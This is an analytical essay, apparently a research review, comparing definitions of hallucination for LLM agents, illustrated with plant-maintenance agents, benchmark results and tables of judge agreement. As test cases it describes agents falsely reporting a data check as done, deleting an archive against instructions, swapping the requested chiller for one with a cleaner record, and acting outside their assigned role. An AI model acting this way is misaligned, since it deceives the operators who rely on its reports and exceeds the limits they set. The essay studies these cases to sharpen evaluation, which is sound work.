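Claims are more worrying when the evidence entails them but nobody could see them in it. Korman and colleagues point out that a few simple axioms may entail a theorem whose proof is a major intellectual achievement. Similarly, 672 flow readings entail their own standard deviation. If a tool returned all the readings as text and an agent guessed the right standard deviation without calculating it, the claim would pass under strict entailment.

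Korman and colleagues' own definition handles this better. It says that a text entails a claim if a typical human reader "would be justified in inferring" it. Nobody can justifiably infer a standard deviation by glancing at a long table, so a checker who followed this definition would look for the calculation in the record.

### Support that falls short of entailment

Strict entailment is also too demanding a standard for diagnosis, because an agent held to it could describe machines but hardly ever diagnose them. Vibration readings, for example, never strictly entail that a bearing is worn, since a loose bolt or a faulty sensor might produce the same readings.

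Philosophers study this problem in a field called confirmation theory. In *Confirmation*, Hájek and Joyce say the field's central task is to understand what it means for evidence to support a hypothesis that it doesn't entail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) treats entailment as total support, and weaker arguments as giving some degree of support.

Language researchers settled on a weaker relation too. NIST's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011) used the standard definition at the time. Under that definition, a text entails a claim if a typical reader would infer that the claim is most likely true. Korman and colleagues instead define entailment by what a reader would be justified in inferring. The two definitions give different results when readers tend to make the same unjustified inference. If most people assumed that any pump a technician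 replaces must have been leaking, the log would entail a leak under the standard definition but not under Korman and colleagues' definition, which is close to Badave and colleagues' informal phrase "warranted by".

"Support" can mean that evidence makes a claim more probable than it was, or that it makes the claim highly probable. Suppose 5% of all pumps are leaking, but 40% of replaced pumps were leaking. A log entry about a replacement then makes a leak eight times as probable, but "The old pump was leaking" is still more likely to be false than true. A checker should therefore require evidence that makes a claim highly probable.

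But high probability isn't enough either. If anomalies occurred in 95% of weeks, an agent could report one without looking at the data and would probably be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) describes a useful safeguard in Clark Glymour's theory of confirmation. Background assumptions may help the evidence support a hypothesis, but they mustn't entail the hypothesis by themselves. A checker could similarly require a claim about a particular machine in a particular week to have some support from observations of that machine.

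Unlike strict entailment, weaker support can also be lost when claims are combined. If the evidence strictly entails each of 20 claims, it entails all of them together. But if each claim is 95% probable and they are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is only about 36%. A version of this problem is the preface paradox, in which an author has good reason to believe every statement in a book and also that the book contains a mistake. The verdict on a long report can therefore depend on whether a checker judges it claim by claim or as a whole. Judging claim by claim at least shows which statements need attention.

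New evidence can also remove support that falls short of strict entailment, though it can never undo an entailment. The log entry supports "The pump needed replacing" until a later entry records that the technician replaced the wrong pump. An agent that made the claim before reading the later entry wasn't hallucinating, but it would be if it repeated the claim afterward.

Support can also weaken along a chain of inferences. The log is some evidence that the pump needed replacing, and a pump's needing replacement is some evidence that the water flow had been low, but the log by itself is poor evidence of low flow. A checker should therefore test each claim against the observations rather than rely on the agent's earlier conclusions.

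### False alarms over a whole run

Badave and colleagues combine steps with "or", so one hallucinated step makes the whole trajectory hallucinated. This is a reasonable definition, because a trajectory with one hallucinated step does contain a hallucination. But real checkers make mistakes, and when steps are combined with "or", those mistakes accumulate across the trajectory.

If a checker wrongly flags a clean step with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag a clean run of n steps with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 5% false-alarm rate per step and eight steps, this is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. To lower the rate for the whole run to 5%, the checker would have to wrongly flag only about 0.64% of clean steps.

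The checker's mistakes may not be independent, so it could flag anywhere from 5% of clean runs, if its false alarms all fell on the same runs, to 40%, if no two fell on the same run. Badave and colleagues' LLM judge flagged even more, 36 of the 71 clean runs (51%), but it gave one verdict per run instead of combining verdicts on each step.

One remedy is to have a second checker confirm every flag. If it has the same 5% false-alarm rate and makes its mistakes independently, both checkers will wrongly flag a clean step only 0.25% of the time, so about 2% of clean eight-step runs will be wrongly flagged. But if each checker catches 90% of hallucinated steps, the two together will catch only 81%. Two language models probably make some of the same mistakes, so the false-alarm rate for whole runs is probably higher than 2%. A simpler option is to test one checker on complete clean runs and adjust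 its strictness until it flags an acceptable share of them.

### A repaired formula

Most of these problems disappear if we separate the question of whether an output is supported from the question of whether it obeys the rules:

unsupported(gₜ) ≡ at least one claim in C(gₜ) is not supported by Eₜ⁺, K and B together

noncompliant(gₜ) ≡ (gₜ breaks a constraint in K) ∨ (gₜ falls outside role(aₜ))

Here gₜ is anything a model wrote at step t, including a final answer, and C(gₜ) is the set of claims the model states or assumes in gₜ. Eₜ⁺ contains the earlier tool calls and their replies. K is the task specification, including the user's request, and B is general background knowledge, including what the tools do. "Supported" means a competent reader would be justified in accepting the claim. If the evidence is contradictory, the claim has to be true whichever side is right. A claim about a particular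 machine also needs some support from observations of that machine.

Anyone who wants a single yes-or-no label can still join the two results with "or". The formula doesn't specify how strong the support has to be, and it probably shouldn't, since a mistaken order to shut down a chiller does more harm than a mistaken remark about one.

Suppose a user asks whether Chiller 9's supply water was warmer than 8°C at noon on Tuesday. The sensor agent requests the reading for that machine and time, and the tool returns "48.2°F". The agent answers, "Yes, it was 9°C." The original formula flags this answer because the tool's output contains neither "9°C" nor "Chiller 9", and neither the task nor the role entails the temperature.

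Under the repaired version, the tool call shows which machine and time the reading belongs to. Background knowledge includes the conversion, (48.2 − 32) × 5/9 = 9, and the user's question gives the limit that makes the answer "yes". Reporting a temperature is also the sensor agent's job, so the answer passes both tests.

Suppose the sensor agent adds, "A stuck valve caused it." Warm water has several possible causes and no tool has examined the valve, so the claim is unsupported. It's also noncompliant, because the sensor agent isn't supposed to diagnose faults. If an earlier tool reply had included an inspection report identifying a stuck valve as the cause, the same sentence would be supported but still noncompliant. The original formula classifies the sentence as a hallucination in both cases, as it does the correct temperature.

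## Should an output be checked against its source or against the world?

Even the repaired formula compares an agent's claims with its evidence rather than with the facts. A correct guess counts as unsupported, and a false claim can pass if misleading records made it reasonable. Liu and colleagues instead treat an output as a hallucination only if it makes a false claim, so they have to specify what makes a claim false.

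Whether an output counts as a hallucination can depend on whether it is checked against its source or against the world. Suppose a model receives the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", and a user asks where Sherlock Holmes lives. The model replies that he is a fictional character and has no real address. Liu and colleagues expect a researcher who studies summaries to call this a hallucination, because it contradicts the passage. A researcher who studies general question answering would disagree, because the reply is true.

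### Truth relative to a reference world

Liu and colleagues' definition makes that choice explicit. It has four parts:

- The reference world model, W, fixes what is true for the purposes of the task. Formally it consists of the possible states of the world, the possible histories of interaction, and rules about which states and histories can go together. In chess, a state is a position, a history is the moves that led to it, and the rules are the rules of chess. But W can also be a single document, a database or a computer program.
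- The view function, V, selects the part of W that is relevant to the input. In the examples, this is the part the model can see.
- The conflict policy, P, settles which source wins when two of them disagree.
- The truth function, T, takes a claim and returns "true", "false" or "unknown".

If x is the input, y the output and C(y) the set of claims in the output, then:

y hallucinates with respect to W and P ≡ T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y)

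In the Sherlock Holmes case, the reply is false if W is the passage and true if W is the real world. Under this definition, calling an output a hallucination therefore requires specifying W.

The view matters only indirectly, because it contains the sources that the conflict policy reconciles. A claim can be false in W even if the model had no access to evidence that it was false. This is the main difference from Badave and colleagues, whose evidence test depends only on what the agent has seen.

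One of Liu and colleagues' examples uses all three values of the truth function. A user asks for the capital of Freedonia and mentions that the country is on the east coast, north of New York. A search returns an encyclopedia article that describes Freedonia as a fictional country in the 1933 Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, with no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that Freedonia has two million people.

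Here W is the whole document collection plus general knowledge, the view is the one article, and the policy ranks retrieved documents above the model's memory and the user's prompt. The claims about the capital and its location are therefore false. The claim about the population is unknown, because no document gives a figure for the fictional country. The answer is a hallucination because it contains at least one false claim.

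The result depends heavily on the policy. If the user were writing a story set in Freedonia, ranking the user's premise above the encyclopedia would make sense. The article would then no longer rule out a capital, and since the user hasn't named one, "The capital is Freedstadt" would be unknown. None of the claims would be false, so the same answer would be acceptable.

### Claims that nobody can settle

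If the model had given only the population figure, it would have made no false claim and so would not have hallucinated, even though it would have invented the number in the same way. Liu and colleagues accept this, and want a checker to mark a claim that can't be evaluated as unknown or ambiguous without automatically treating it as a hallucination. Badave and colleagues require the evidence to contain or entail every claim, so the population figure is a hallucination under their definition.

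"Unknown" resembles the neutral label from natural language inference, which applies when the evidence neither supports nor contradicts a claim. A claim is unknown if the reference world doesn't determine whether it's true. The two labels coincide when the reference world is just the source document. When the reference world includes more than that document, many neutral claims turn out to be true or false.

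A good argument for counting only false claims as hallucinations is that a strict test of support doesn't always separate true answers from false ones. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, with no documents supplied. It answers "Haruki Murakami", which is a hallucination because the winner was Jon Fosse. But if the model had answered "Jon Fosse", the empty evidence set wouldn't have supported that answer either. A strict test would give both answers the same label, which wouldn't help anyone decide which to believe. We could fix the test by counting the model's background knowledge as evidence, but then we would need a way to distinguish that knowledge from the model's other output.

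The argument for treating every claim as a hallucination unless the source entails it is strongest where records are thin. Suppose an agent reports a bearing temperature of 61°C, but the bearing has no temperature sensor. Nobody can show that the figure is wrong, so a checker that uses the plant's records as its reference world has to return "unknown", and a technician may shut the machine down because of an invented number. Inventions are hardest to refute where there is least information, and agents are probably most likely to invent there too. Checking whether the source supports the figure catches the invention immediately. This requires only the record of the run, which the checker has, and not a complete account of the world, which it almost never has.

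So neither rule works in every case. But the two differ less than they seem to, because Liu and colleagues leave some choices to the checker, and those choices can make the rules agree.

One such choice is whether to treat the source as complete. In the earnings example, the summary says the chief executive praised the company's strong performance, while the article says the executive blamed supply problems for the shortfall. Liu and colleagues mark the praise as false because it contradicts that explanation, but an executive could do both in one announcement. Their stipulation that the article is a complete description of the events supports the verdict better. If the article is complete, anything it omits didn't happen, so every unsupported claim about those events is false. The world-model definition then gives the same results as a strict test of support.

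Another choice is which claims to extract. In the Chiller 6 run, the summarising agent reported anomalies after the detection tool returned nothing. If W is the plant, the claim that there were anomalies is true or false depending on how the water flowed. If W is the record of the run, the claim is unknown and the report passes. But if the checker extracts the claim that the agents detected anomalies, that claim is false whether W is the plant or the record.

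We could go further and say that anyone who makes a plain assertion also claims to have grounds for it. Every unsupported assertion would then include a false claim, and the two definitions would agree completely.

### A benchmark that penalises lucky guesses

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) turns the world-model definition into a benchmark, and its scoring comes close to this last reading. It uses three settings in which a program can compute the truth: small grid-based games, chess, and the Linux command line. In the Linux setting, W is the full state of the computer's files and processes. The model sees only a long transcript of commands and their output, and answers questions about it.

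About a fifth of the 529 Linux questions test whether the model recognises that the transcript is insufficient. When the right response is "cannot determine", a definite answer counts as a hallucination. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed 23.1% of these questions, compared with at most 2.8% in any other category. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 failed 73.1%. Newer models have since replaced both, but the scoring rule is the relevant point here.

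The benchmark's scoring of guesses doesn't fit the definition very well. If a question is about a file that doesn't appear in the transcript, the file either exists on the computer or it doesn't, so a definite answer is true or false in W. A model that guessed correctly would have made no false claim, but the benchmark would still penalise it. The scoring makes sense only if a definite answer also implies that the transcript settles the question. I think this is the right way to score a guess, but it tests whether the transcript supports the answer, which brings back the evidence set that the definition was meant to do without.

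The chess questions illustrate the conflict policy. In one version, the model receives a diagram of the board and a line of text encoding the same position, except that two of the pieces are swapped in the text. Under the policy, the diagram is authoritative. GPT-5.5 got 0.3% of the questions wrong without the text and 4.0% wrong with it. If the text had been authoritative instead, some of the wrong answers would presumably have counted as right.

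### What the world-model definition leaves open

Liu and colleagues concede that three of these choices remain open. They leave the extraction of claims to the benchmark's designer, and they accept that policies for handling conflicting sources may be subjective. They also admit that general question answering has no single complete reference world, so someone has to build one. They suggest using a limited, dated reference, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines, and say this checks consistency with that reference rather than absolute truth.

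Outside games and simulations, checking an output against "the world" means checking it against another source, usually a bigger one. That source can have mistakes and gaps too, as a snapshot of Wikipedia does. An evaluator therefore has to decide which source to use and what to do about claims it doesn't settle.

Liu and colleagues reply that everyone who measures hallucination already makes these decisions, often without reporting them. For example, they consider the benchmark FavaBench fairly well specified because its retrieval logs show what the model had access to. They consider HaluEval less well specified because it's sometimes unclear both what the model had access to and what counts as true. This defence seems fair, since two researchers who disagree about Sherlock Holmes can use the definition to identify what they disagree about, even though it won't settle which of them is right.

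Liu and colleagues' formula also doesn't match their description of hallucination. They describe it as inaccurate *internal* world modelling that shows in the output. They want to exclude cases in which the world model is accurate but the plan is bad, and cases in which the model internally represents its uncertainty but has learned to sound confident. But their formula uses only the output, so it classifies a false, confident claim as a hallucination whatever the model's internal state. Elsewhere in the paper they accept that a model with an excellent internal world model could still hallucinate through overconfidence, which agrees with the formula but not with the exclusion.

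It seems better to keep the formula and treat inaccurate internal modelling as one possible cause of hallucination. A checker can read an output, but would have to do research to find out what the model represents internally.

The distinction does help Liu and colleagues reply to Kalai and colleagues, who attribute much hallucination to tests that reward guessing more than admitting ignorance. Liu and colleagues agree that training a model to admit uncertainty would reduce false claims. But an agent that hasn't detected the "Submit" button on a web page still can't submit the form, even if it correctly reports that it's unsure what to do.

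### Comparison with an ideal function

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) compare a model's outputs with those of an assumed function f, which gives the "only correct output" for every possible input, so they don't have to choose a source. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's for at least one input. This makes hallucination a property of a model over its whole training rather than of a particular output.

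The definition is simple enough to support a proof. Xu and colleagues number every trained version of every model on a list, and every possible input. They then construct f so that its answer to input 0 differs from version 0's answer, its answer to input 1 differs from version 1's, and so on. Every version is wrong about at least one input, so every model on the list hallucinates with respect to f. The argument works for any list that a computer program could generate, including a list of one model. They conclude that no amount of training can eliminate hallucination from a model that people use as a general problem solver.

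The proof is sound, but the definition leaves out most of what the other definitions cover. First, it doesn't account for the many questions that have more than one good answer. One of Xu and colleagues' examples pairs the question "Is shark a fish or mammal?" with the output "Fish." Under a literal reading of the definition, a model that answered "A shark is a fish" would be hallucinating. The idea of a single correct output makes little sense for summaries, where thousands of different texts might be acceptable.

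The definition also treats all mistakes alike. If a model adds the binary numbers 10 and 11 and gets anything other than 101, its answer differs from f in the same way as an invented court case does.

The formal definition also counts refusals as hallucinations. If the correct output is "Fish.", then "I don't know" is a mismatch like any other. Xu and colleagues remark that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, but this holds only if refusals are excluded first.

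The definition also doesn't help us choose between a source and the world. In the earlier example, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, and a user asks where they took place according to the document. Whoever specifies f has to decide whether f returns "Mars" or "Paris", and the definition takes that decision as given. Liu and colleagues treat comparison with a fixed correct answer as the special case of their own framework in which the reference world never changes and the truth function only looks up the answer.

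*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* adopts the ideal-function definition as its formal one, and concludes from the proof that developers should aim to manage hallucination because they can't eliminate it. The proof gives little support for this advice, though the advice may be good. Because f is constructed to make every model on the list fail, the result doesn't indicate how often a model will be wrong about chillers or vaccines. Xu and colleagues also say that their theorem doesn't apply when a model gets information about f from outside its training examples, for instance by searching a database. An agent that reads sensor data also gets information this way.

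### The same answers under two criteria

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) found in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* that the choice of criterion changes a large number of labels, which makes the choice more important.

A typical benchmark for hallucination detectors has a list of questions with short reference answers, such as "Melbourne". A model answers the questions, and an automatic method labels each answer as hallucinated or not by comparing it with the reference. Researchers then test their detectors against those labels. Most of these researchers want to know whether an answer is factually correct, but the automatic method may be testing whether the reference supports it.

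Valjakka and colleagues define each criterion as a function that returns 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. Here a is the answer, R is the set of reference answers and c is a claim in a:

y_faith(a, R) = 1 if, for at least one claim c, R ⊭ c

y_fact(a, R) = 1 if, for at least one claim c, R ⊨ ¬c, or c is verifiable and not true

They put the reference on the left of ⊨ and the claim on the right, as logicians do. The first function returns 1 if the reference fails to support any claim in the answer. The second returns 1 only if a claim contradicts the reference or gets a specific, checkable detail wrong, such as a name or a date. This table adapts their examples for the question "What is the capital of France?", whose reference answer is "Paris".

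| Answer | y_faith | y_fact |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris." | 0 | 0 |
| "Paris, which lies on the Seine." | 1 | 0 |
| "Paris, founded in 1887." | 1 | 1 |
| "Lyon." | 1 | 1 |
| "I am not sure." | 0 | 0 |

The criteria disagree only about the second answer, which adds something true that isn't in the reference. Chatbots add such details all the time.

y_fact measures factual correctness under what Liu and colleagues call a conflict policy, which here gives the reference priority over other sources. Annotators compared each answer with the reference first, and consulted Wikipedia or the web only if the reference didn't settle a claim. If a reference answer was wrong or out of date, the error would carry over into the labels.

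Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from three public collections, one of trivia, one of questions that require combining several facts, and one of questions that invite common misconceptions. Three small open-weight models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) answered each question, giving 900 answers. One person labelled all of them for factual correctness and found hallucinations in 38.0% of Gemma's answers, 44.7% of Llama's and 51.0% of Mistral's. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271 (Cohen's kappa 0.808). People can evidently judge factual correctness fairly consistently, at least for short answers.

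The automatic methods did much worse. The most extreme was a strict test that labelled an answer as hallucinated if an NLI model gave less than a 50% probability that the reference entailed it. Its kappa with the human labels was between 0.025 and 0.053 on the three sets of answers, barely better than chance. Between 98.3% and 99.4% of its errors were false alarms. In all, it flagged 468 of the 499 answers that the human labeller had accepted.

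Some of this may be due to the set-up rather than the criterion. The NLI model compared the answer with the reference without using the question, and the single word "Melbourne" doesn't entail "The River Yarra flows through Melbourne" on its own. But tuning the threshold to the human labels, which is possible only when those labels already exist, raised kappa only to between 0.217 and 0.395. Measuring word overlap between the answer and the reference gave broadly similar agreement but the opposite kind of error, mostly missing hallucinations.

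### One change to the prompt

Valjakka and colleagues also tested seven LLM judges with different prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim the reference answer doesn't support, and barred the judge from using outside knowledge. The factual-correctness prompt limited hallucinations to contradictions and false specific details, and specified that a claim can be absent from the reference without contradicting it. The table gives each judge's kappa with the human labels, first under the faithfulness prompt, then under the factual-correctness prompt.

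| Judge | Llama's answers | Gemma's answers | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 → 0.779 | 0.240 → 0.766 | 0.021 → 0.619 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 → 0.756 | 0.498 → 0.770 | 0.194 → 0.626 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.536 → 0.655 | 0.592 → 0.686 | 0.389 → 0.601 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 → 0.764 | 0.740 → 0.764 | 0.693 → 0.706 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.567 → 0.591 | 0.463 → 0.623 | 0.378 → 0.496 |
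| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 → 0.483 | 0.376 → 0.607 | 0.213 → 0.428 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.370 → 0.303 | 0.227 → 0.470 | 0.278 → 0.218 |

GPT-5.4's judgments changed the most. Under the faithfulness prompt, it flagged 381 of the 499 acceptable answers, including 144 of Mistral's 147. Under the factual-correctness prompt, it flagged 76. The number of hallucinations it missed rose from 4 to 47 out of 401, but its agreement with the human labels improved greatly.

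Claude Opus 4.7 changed little, because it already agreed well with the human labels under the faithfulness prompt. That doesn't necessarily make it the better judge, since the prompt's instruction was to flag anything the reference didn't support. GPT-5.4 seems to have applied this literally, while Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have let many true additions pass. Which of them did better depends on what the prompt's writer wanted. Valjakka and colleagues don't know why the two models differed, and conclude only that a judge's default reading of an ambiguous criterion affects the result.

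The smallest models were less predictable. With the factual-correctness prompt, Llama-3-8B missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral's answers, although it had passed a check on six simple cases. Perhaps it could apply the rule but lacked the factual knowledge needed to detect the false details.

The two prompts differed in format as well as criterion, because the factual-correctness prompt also gave the judge a series of yes-or-no questions to work through. To separate the two effects, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short and a structured version for each criterion and gave all four to GPT-5-mini. For faithfulness, agreement with the human labels was lower with the structured version (kappa 0.305) than with the short one (0.409). For factual correctness, it was slightly higher with the structured version (0.739) than with the short one (0.714). Most of the difference in agreement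 therefore came from the criterion.

In a further experiment, Valjakka and colleagues tested whether true but unsupported additions were to blame. They took 140 answers that both human labellers had accepted and had another model delete everything except the core answer, without adding or rewording anything. For example, an answer that correctly named Melbourne as the city on the River Yarra lost a clause saying that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria. After a human check, they excluded two answers in which the deletion had gone wrong.

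GPT-5-mini then judged both versions of the other 138 answers with the faithfulness prompt. It flagged 73 of the originals (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened versions (23.2%). Shortening cleared 45 answers and caused 4 new false alarms. The additions therefore explain more than half of the false alarms, but 28 answers remained flagged after losing most of their words.

These results come from English questions with short references, and the models that answered them were small and fairly old. Of the 900 answers, 258 stopped mid-text because they reached a length limit. Judges agreed with the human labeller less often on those answers, and agreement also fell with length among complete answers. The three best judges disagreed with the labeller on 4–5% of the shortest answers but on 18–19% of the longest complete ones, so long reports could be even harder to judge.

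### When the source is the right standard

The false alarms are errors only relative to factual correctness, which is what the human labels measured, so none of this is evidence that faithfulness is a bad criterion. If the NLI model flagged "Paris, which lies on the Seine" because the reference doesn't mention the Seine, the flag was correct as a judgment of faithfulness. Nobody labelled the 900 answers for faithfulness, so we can't tell from this study which method would have been best at judging it.

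Valjakka and colleagues say that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries and for retrieval, where a model answers from documents it has looked up. Readers expect these outputs to tell them what the source says. If a model summarizing a rental contract adds that the tenant may sublet with the landlord's consent, this may be true under local law. But if the contract doesn't mention subletting, the summary gives the reader a false belief about the contract. A trivia answer carries no such implication, because someone who asks about the River Yarra doesn't care whether the fact about Victoria came from the answer key.

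Maintenance reports are more like summaries in this respect. A technician who reads that the water is at 7°C assumes that an instrument measured it, and may act on the figure without checking it. Badave and colleagues therefore have good reason to test their agents against the evidence. Their definition would work much less well for a chatbot that answers general questions from memory.

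## When does breaking a constraint or a role count as hallucination?

The other two conditions in Badave and colleagues' definition, task and role, have less to do with truth. An agent can skip a required check without saying anything false, or do another agent's job and get the right answer. Their formula counts both as hallucinations. Some researchers agree that disobeying an instruction can be a hallucination, while others treat it as a separate kind of error unless the agent is also wrong about its surroundings.

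### Obeying a rule and having evidence

Entailment depends on truth, but a rule isn't true or false, and nobody can learn the state of a chiller from it. A rule only determines which outputs comply. Suppose a sensor reports a water temperature of 7°C, and the user has set three rules.

- "Give temperatures in Celsius, to one decimal place." The answer "44.6°F" breaks this rule, although the reading entails it. The answer "17.0°C" obeys the rule and is false.
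- "Check the data for gaps before forecasting." No single sentence can obey or break this rule. A checker needs the order of the tool calls and may have to wait, because a check that hasn't happened yet only becomes a missing check when the forecast starts.
- "Don't use the shutdown tool." An agent breaks this rule the moment it calls the tool, whatever it believes or writes. An agent that does nothing at all obeys it.

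Entailment and obedience also have opposite standards for things left unmentioned. The claim that there was a leak fails if the evidence doesn't mention one, but an agent that calls a tool the rules don't mention has broken no rule.

Badave and colleagues require that the task contain or entail an output as well as permit it. This gives odd results for tool calls. A call to the shutdown tool passes the containment test because the task names the tool in order to forbid it, so the call fails only on the constraint. A call to an ordinary download tool that the task never mentions fails the containment test, even though it breaks no constraint. For rules, the only useful test is whether the output satisfies them.

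### Hallucination as disobedience

Du, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave one of the broadest definitions of hallucinations in *Quantifying and Attributing the Hallucination of Large Language Models via Association Analysis*: "generations of the model that violate the human instructions". They had a good reason to leave truth out of the definition. Someone who asks for a novel wants invented people, and someone who asks what would follow if insulators conducted electricity wants the model to reason from a false premise.

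They also wrote the definition as a formula:

P(Y\*|C,I,T) ≠ P(Y|C,I,T)

Here Y is the ideal output, Y\* is the model's output, C is the context (such as earlier dialogue), I is the instruction and T is the task. The formula compares probabilities, so it doesn't test whether a particular output breaks an instruction. Taken literally, it would count a model as hallucinating even if the model obeyed every instruction but worded its answers differently from the ideal. The definition in words is clearer, but it would count a sonnet with thirteen lines instead of fourteen as a hallucination.

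Fiction is not a reason to accept that. Liu and colleagues let the checker choose the reference world, which for a novel could be the story so far. A model can then invent a detective without hallucinating, but it hallucinates if the detective dies in chapter two and is alive again in chapter five.

The broad view has a better argument for agents, because most of what an agent does isn't a statement. Zhang and colleagues' MIRAGE-Bench has one category of hallucination for actions that violate the task's objective, overstep its constraints or pursue an irrelevant goal. Another covers actions that conflict with the interaction history, such as repeating a completed step or ignoring an earlier result. An agent could do any of these without believing anything false.

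Badave and colleagues don't count repetition by itself as hallucination, and this difference in definition could affect published rates. In one MIRAGE-Bench test, the agent's history contains repeated actions that it should notice and abandon. Among the eleven models with complete results, all now well out of date, hallucination rates ranged from 22.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 59.1% for Llama 3.1 70B.

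Zhang and colleagues distinguish hallucinated actions from merely wrong ones by tracing hallucinated actions to information the agent has fabricated or misperceived, which narrows their own definition. An agent that correctly reads "Do not delete the archive" and deletes it anyway has violated the task's constraints without misperceiving anything. The deletion is a hallucination under their categories, but only a wrong action if hallucinations are identified by their cause.

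### Hallucination as false belief

Liu and colleagues make this distinction more firmly, reserving "hallucination" for an incorrect belief about the state of the environment. This excludes planning errors. It also excludes instruction-following errors, in which the agent's beliefs are correct but it ignores the goal.

A false belief about instructions can also be a hallucination under Liu and colleagues' definition, because their reference world includes the history of the interaction. Suppose a user asks about Chiller 6 and the agent downloads data for Chiller 9. If the agent first wrote "The user wants data for Chiller 9", it misunderstood the request and so hallucinated. If it made the same tool call after writing "Chiller 9 has a cleaner record, so I'll use that instead", it understood the request and ignored it. Badave and colleagues' prompt for their LLM judge lists downloading data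 for the wrong chiller as an example of hallucination, regardless of the agent's reasoning.

A checker who follows Liu and colleagues therefore has to infer the agent's beliefs from what it wrote, but the agent may have written nothing useful, and the reasoning it wrote down may not be the real reason for its action. This difficulty is the main practical argument for the broad view. The owner of a deleted archive also cares little about what the agent believed when it deleted the files.

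The main argument for the narrow view is that the errors call for different repairs. An agent that wrongly treats an archive as backed up needs better information about backups. If the agent has correctly identified that there is no backup and deletes the archive against instructions, better information won't help, but removing its delete tool will. An engineer can't tell which repair to make from a single hallucination rate covering both errors. The rate may also mislead other readers, who will probably assume that a system with a high rate often makes things up.

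### Three cases

We can compare the two views on a request in which a user asks the agents to check Chiller 9's past data for gaps, then forecast its energy use for next week.

In the first case, the forecasting agent skips the check, and the final answer gives the forecast without mentioning gaps. In the second, it also skips the check, but the final answer includes the sentence "We checked the data and found no gaps." In the third, the agents check the data, but then the sensor agent runs the forecasting tool itself. It reports the tool's result accurately, and the forecast turns out to be right.

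| Is it a hallucination? | Skipped check | Skipped check reported as done | Correct forecast by the wrong agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only if the instructions assigned the forecast to another agent |
| Zhang and colleagues, by category | Yes | Yes | Only if the task's constraints covered who should make the forecast |
| Zhang and colleagues, by cause | Only if the agent fabricated or misperceived something | Yes | Only if the agent fabricated or misperceived something |
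| Liu and colleagues | Only if the answer implies that the check took place | Yes | No |
| Badave and colleagues' formula | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Everyone counts the false report as hallucination. The statement "We checked the data" contradicts the record of the run, which Liu and colleagues include in the reference world. The claim that there were no gaps might be true, but it was made without checking the data.

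The skipped check is harder to judge than it seems, because a user who asked for a check may well assume that it was done before the forecast was given. If a checker treats the answer as claiming this, the omission becomes a false report and the narrow view counts it too. A sensible limit is to count the omission only if an ordinary reader would take the answer to mean that the work was complete. "All the steps you asked for are done" would qualify, but a bare figure for next week's energy use probably wouldn't.

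Badave and colleagues' procedural type covers both skipping a step and falsely claiming to have done one. Both appear to be common, since their reviewers located 57 procedural errors in actions and 58 in thoughts or final responses. This division is only rough, because an agent can also fabricate a step in an action. Measuring how often the agents made false claims about their work would require separate labels for the two kinds of error.

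In the third case, the user receives a forecast that a suitable tool produced from checked data. The sensor agent's behaviour may still be a problem. Perhaps the forecasting agent would have chosen better settings or warned the user about a holiday that week, and next time the forecast may be worse. But nobody has received false or unsupported information, so it seems better to record a scope error and keep "hallucination" for the false report.

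### What a role contains

Badave and colleagues describe an agent's role only as its "operational mandate". Software engineers had described roles in more detail long before anyone built agents from language models. Wooldridge, Jennings and Kinny, in *The Gaia Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design*, treat a system of agents as an organisation of interacting roles. *Agent-Oriented Software Construction*, a set of university slides on the method, lists a role's four attributes as its responsibilities, its permissions, the computations it performs and the protocols it uses to interact with other roles.

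Outputs are easier to check if the role is divided slightly differently, into tasks, permissions, duties and limits on knowledge. The examples here are for an invented sensor agent.

| Part of the role | Example | What the checker asks | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | It retrieves sensor readings. | Is this step the agent's kind of work? | A description of each agent's work |
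| Permission | It may read the sensor database but may not issue work orders. | Did the agent have the right to do this? | A list of rights and a record of tool calls |
| Duty | It must report missing readings. | Did the duty apply, and did the agent carry it out? | What the agent received, what it sent and when the duty fell due |
| Limit on knowledge | It may use sensor readings but not notes about staff. | Could the agent have known this from what it may see? | The part of the evidence that is open to this role |

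An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. The sensor agent that ran the forecasting tool went beyond its task, but it may have had permission if the system's designers gave it access to the tool. An agent that does nothing can fail a duty without exceeding its permissions. Because "outside its role" can refer to any of these tests, two careful reviewers could disagree about the same step.

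### Knowing more than the role allows

Researchers have studied limits on knowledge mostly in models that play characters. *Character-LLM* (2023) introduced the term "character hallucination" for cases where a character displays knowledge that doesn't fit their identity or era. *From Persona to Personalization* (2024), a survey of role-playing agents, gives the example of a Shakespeare who knows about the Second World War.

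A model playing a character can draw on knowledge the character shouldn't have, so giving it more information, the usual remedy for hallucination, doesn't help. *Character-LLM* trained models on scenes in which a persistent questioner asks the character about things they shouldn't know, and the character responds with puzzlement. A few of these scenes were enough to train the models to claim ignorance on new questions too.

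Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, tested whether models playing a character go beyond what the character could know because they don't notice the limit or because they don't respect it. They used 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. The model first answered whether its character knew of something from a later period or another fictional world. In a separate run, it answered a multiple-choice question about the same thing, and the correct choice was always to decline.

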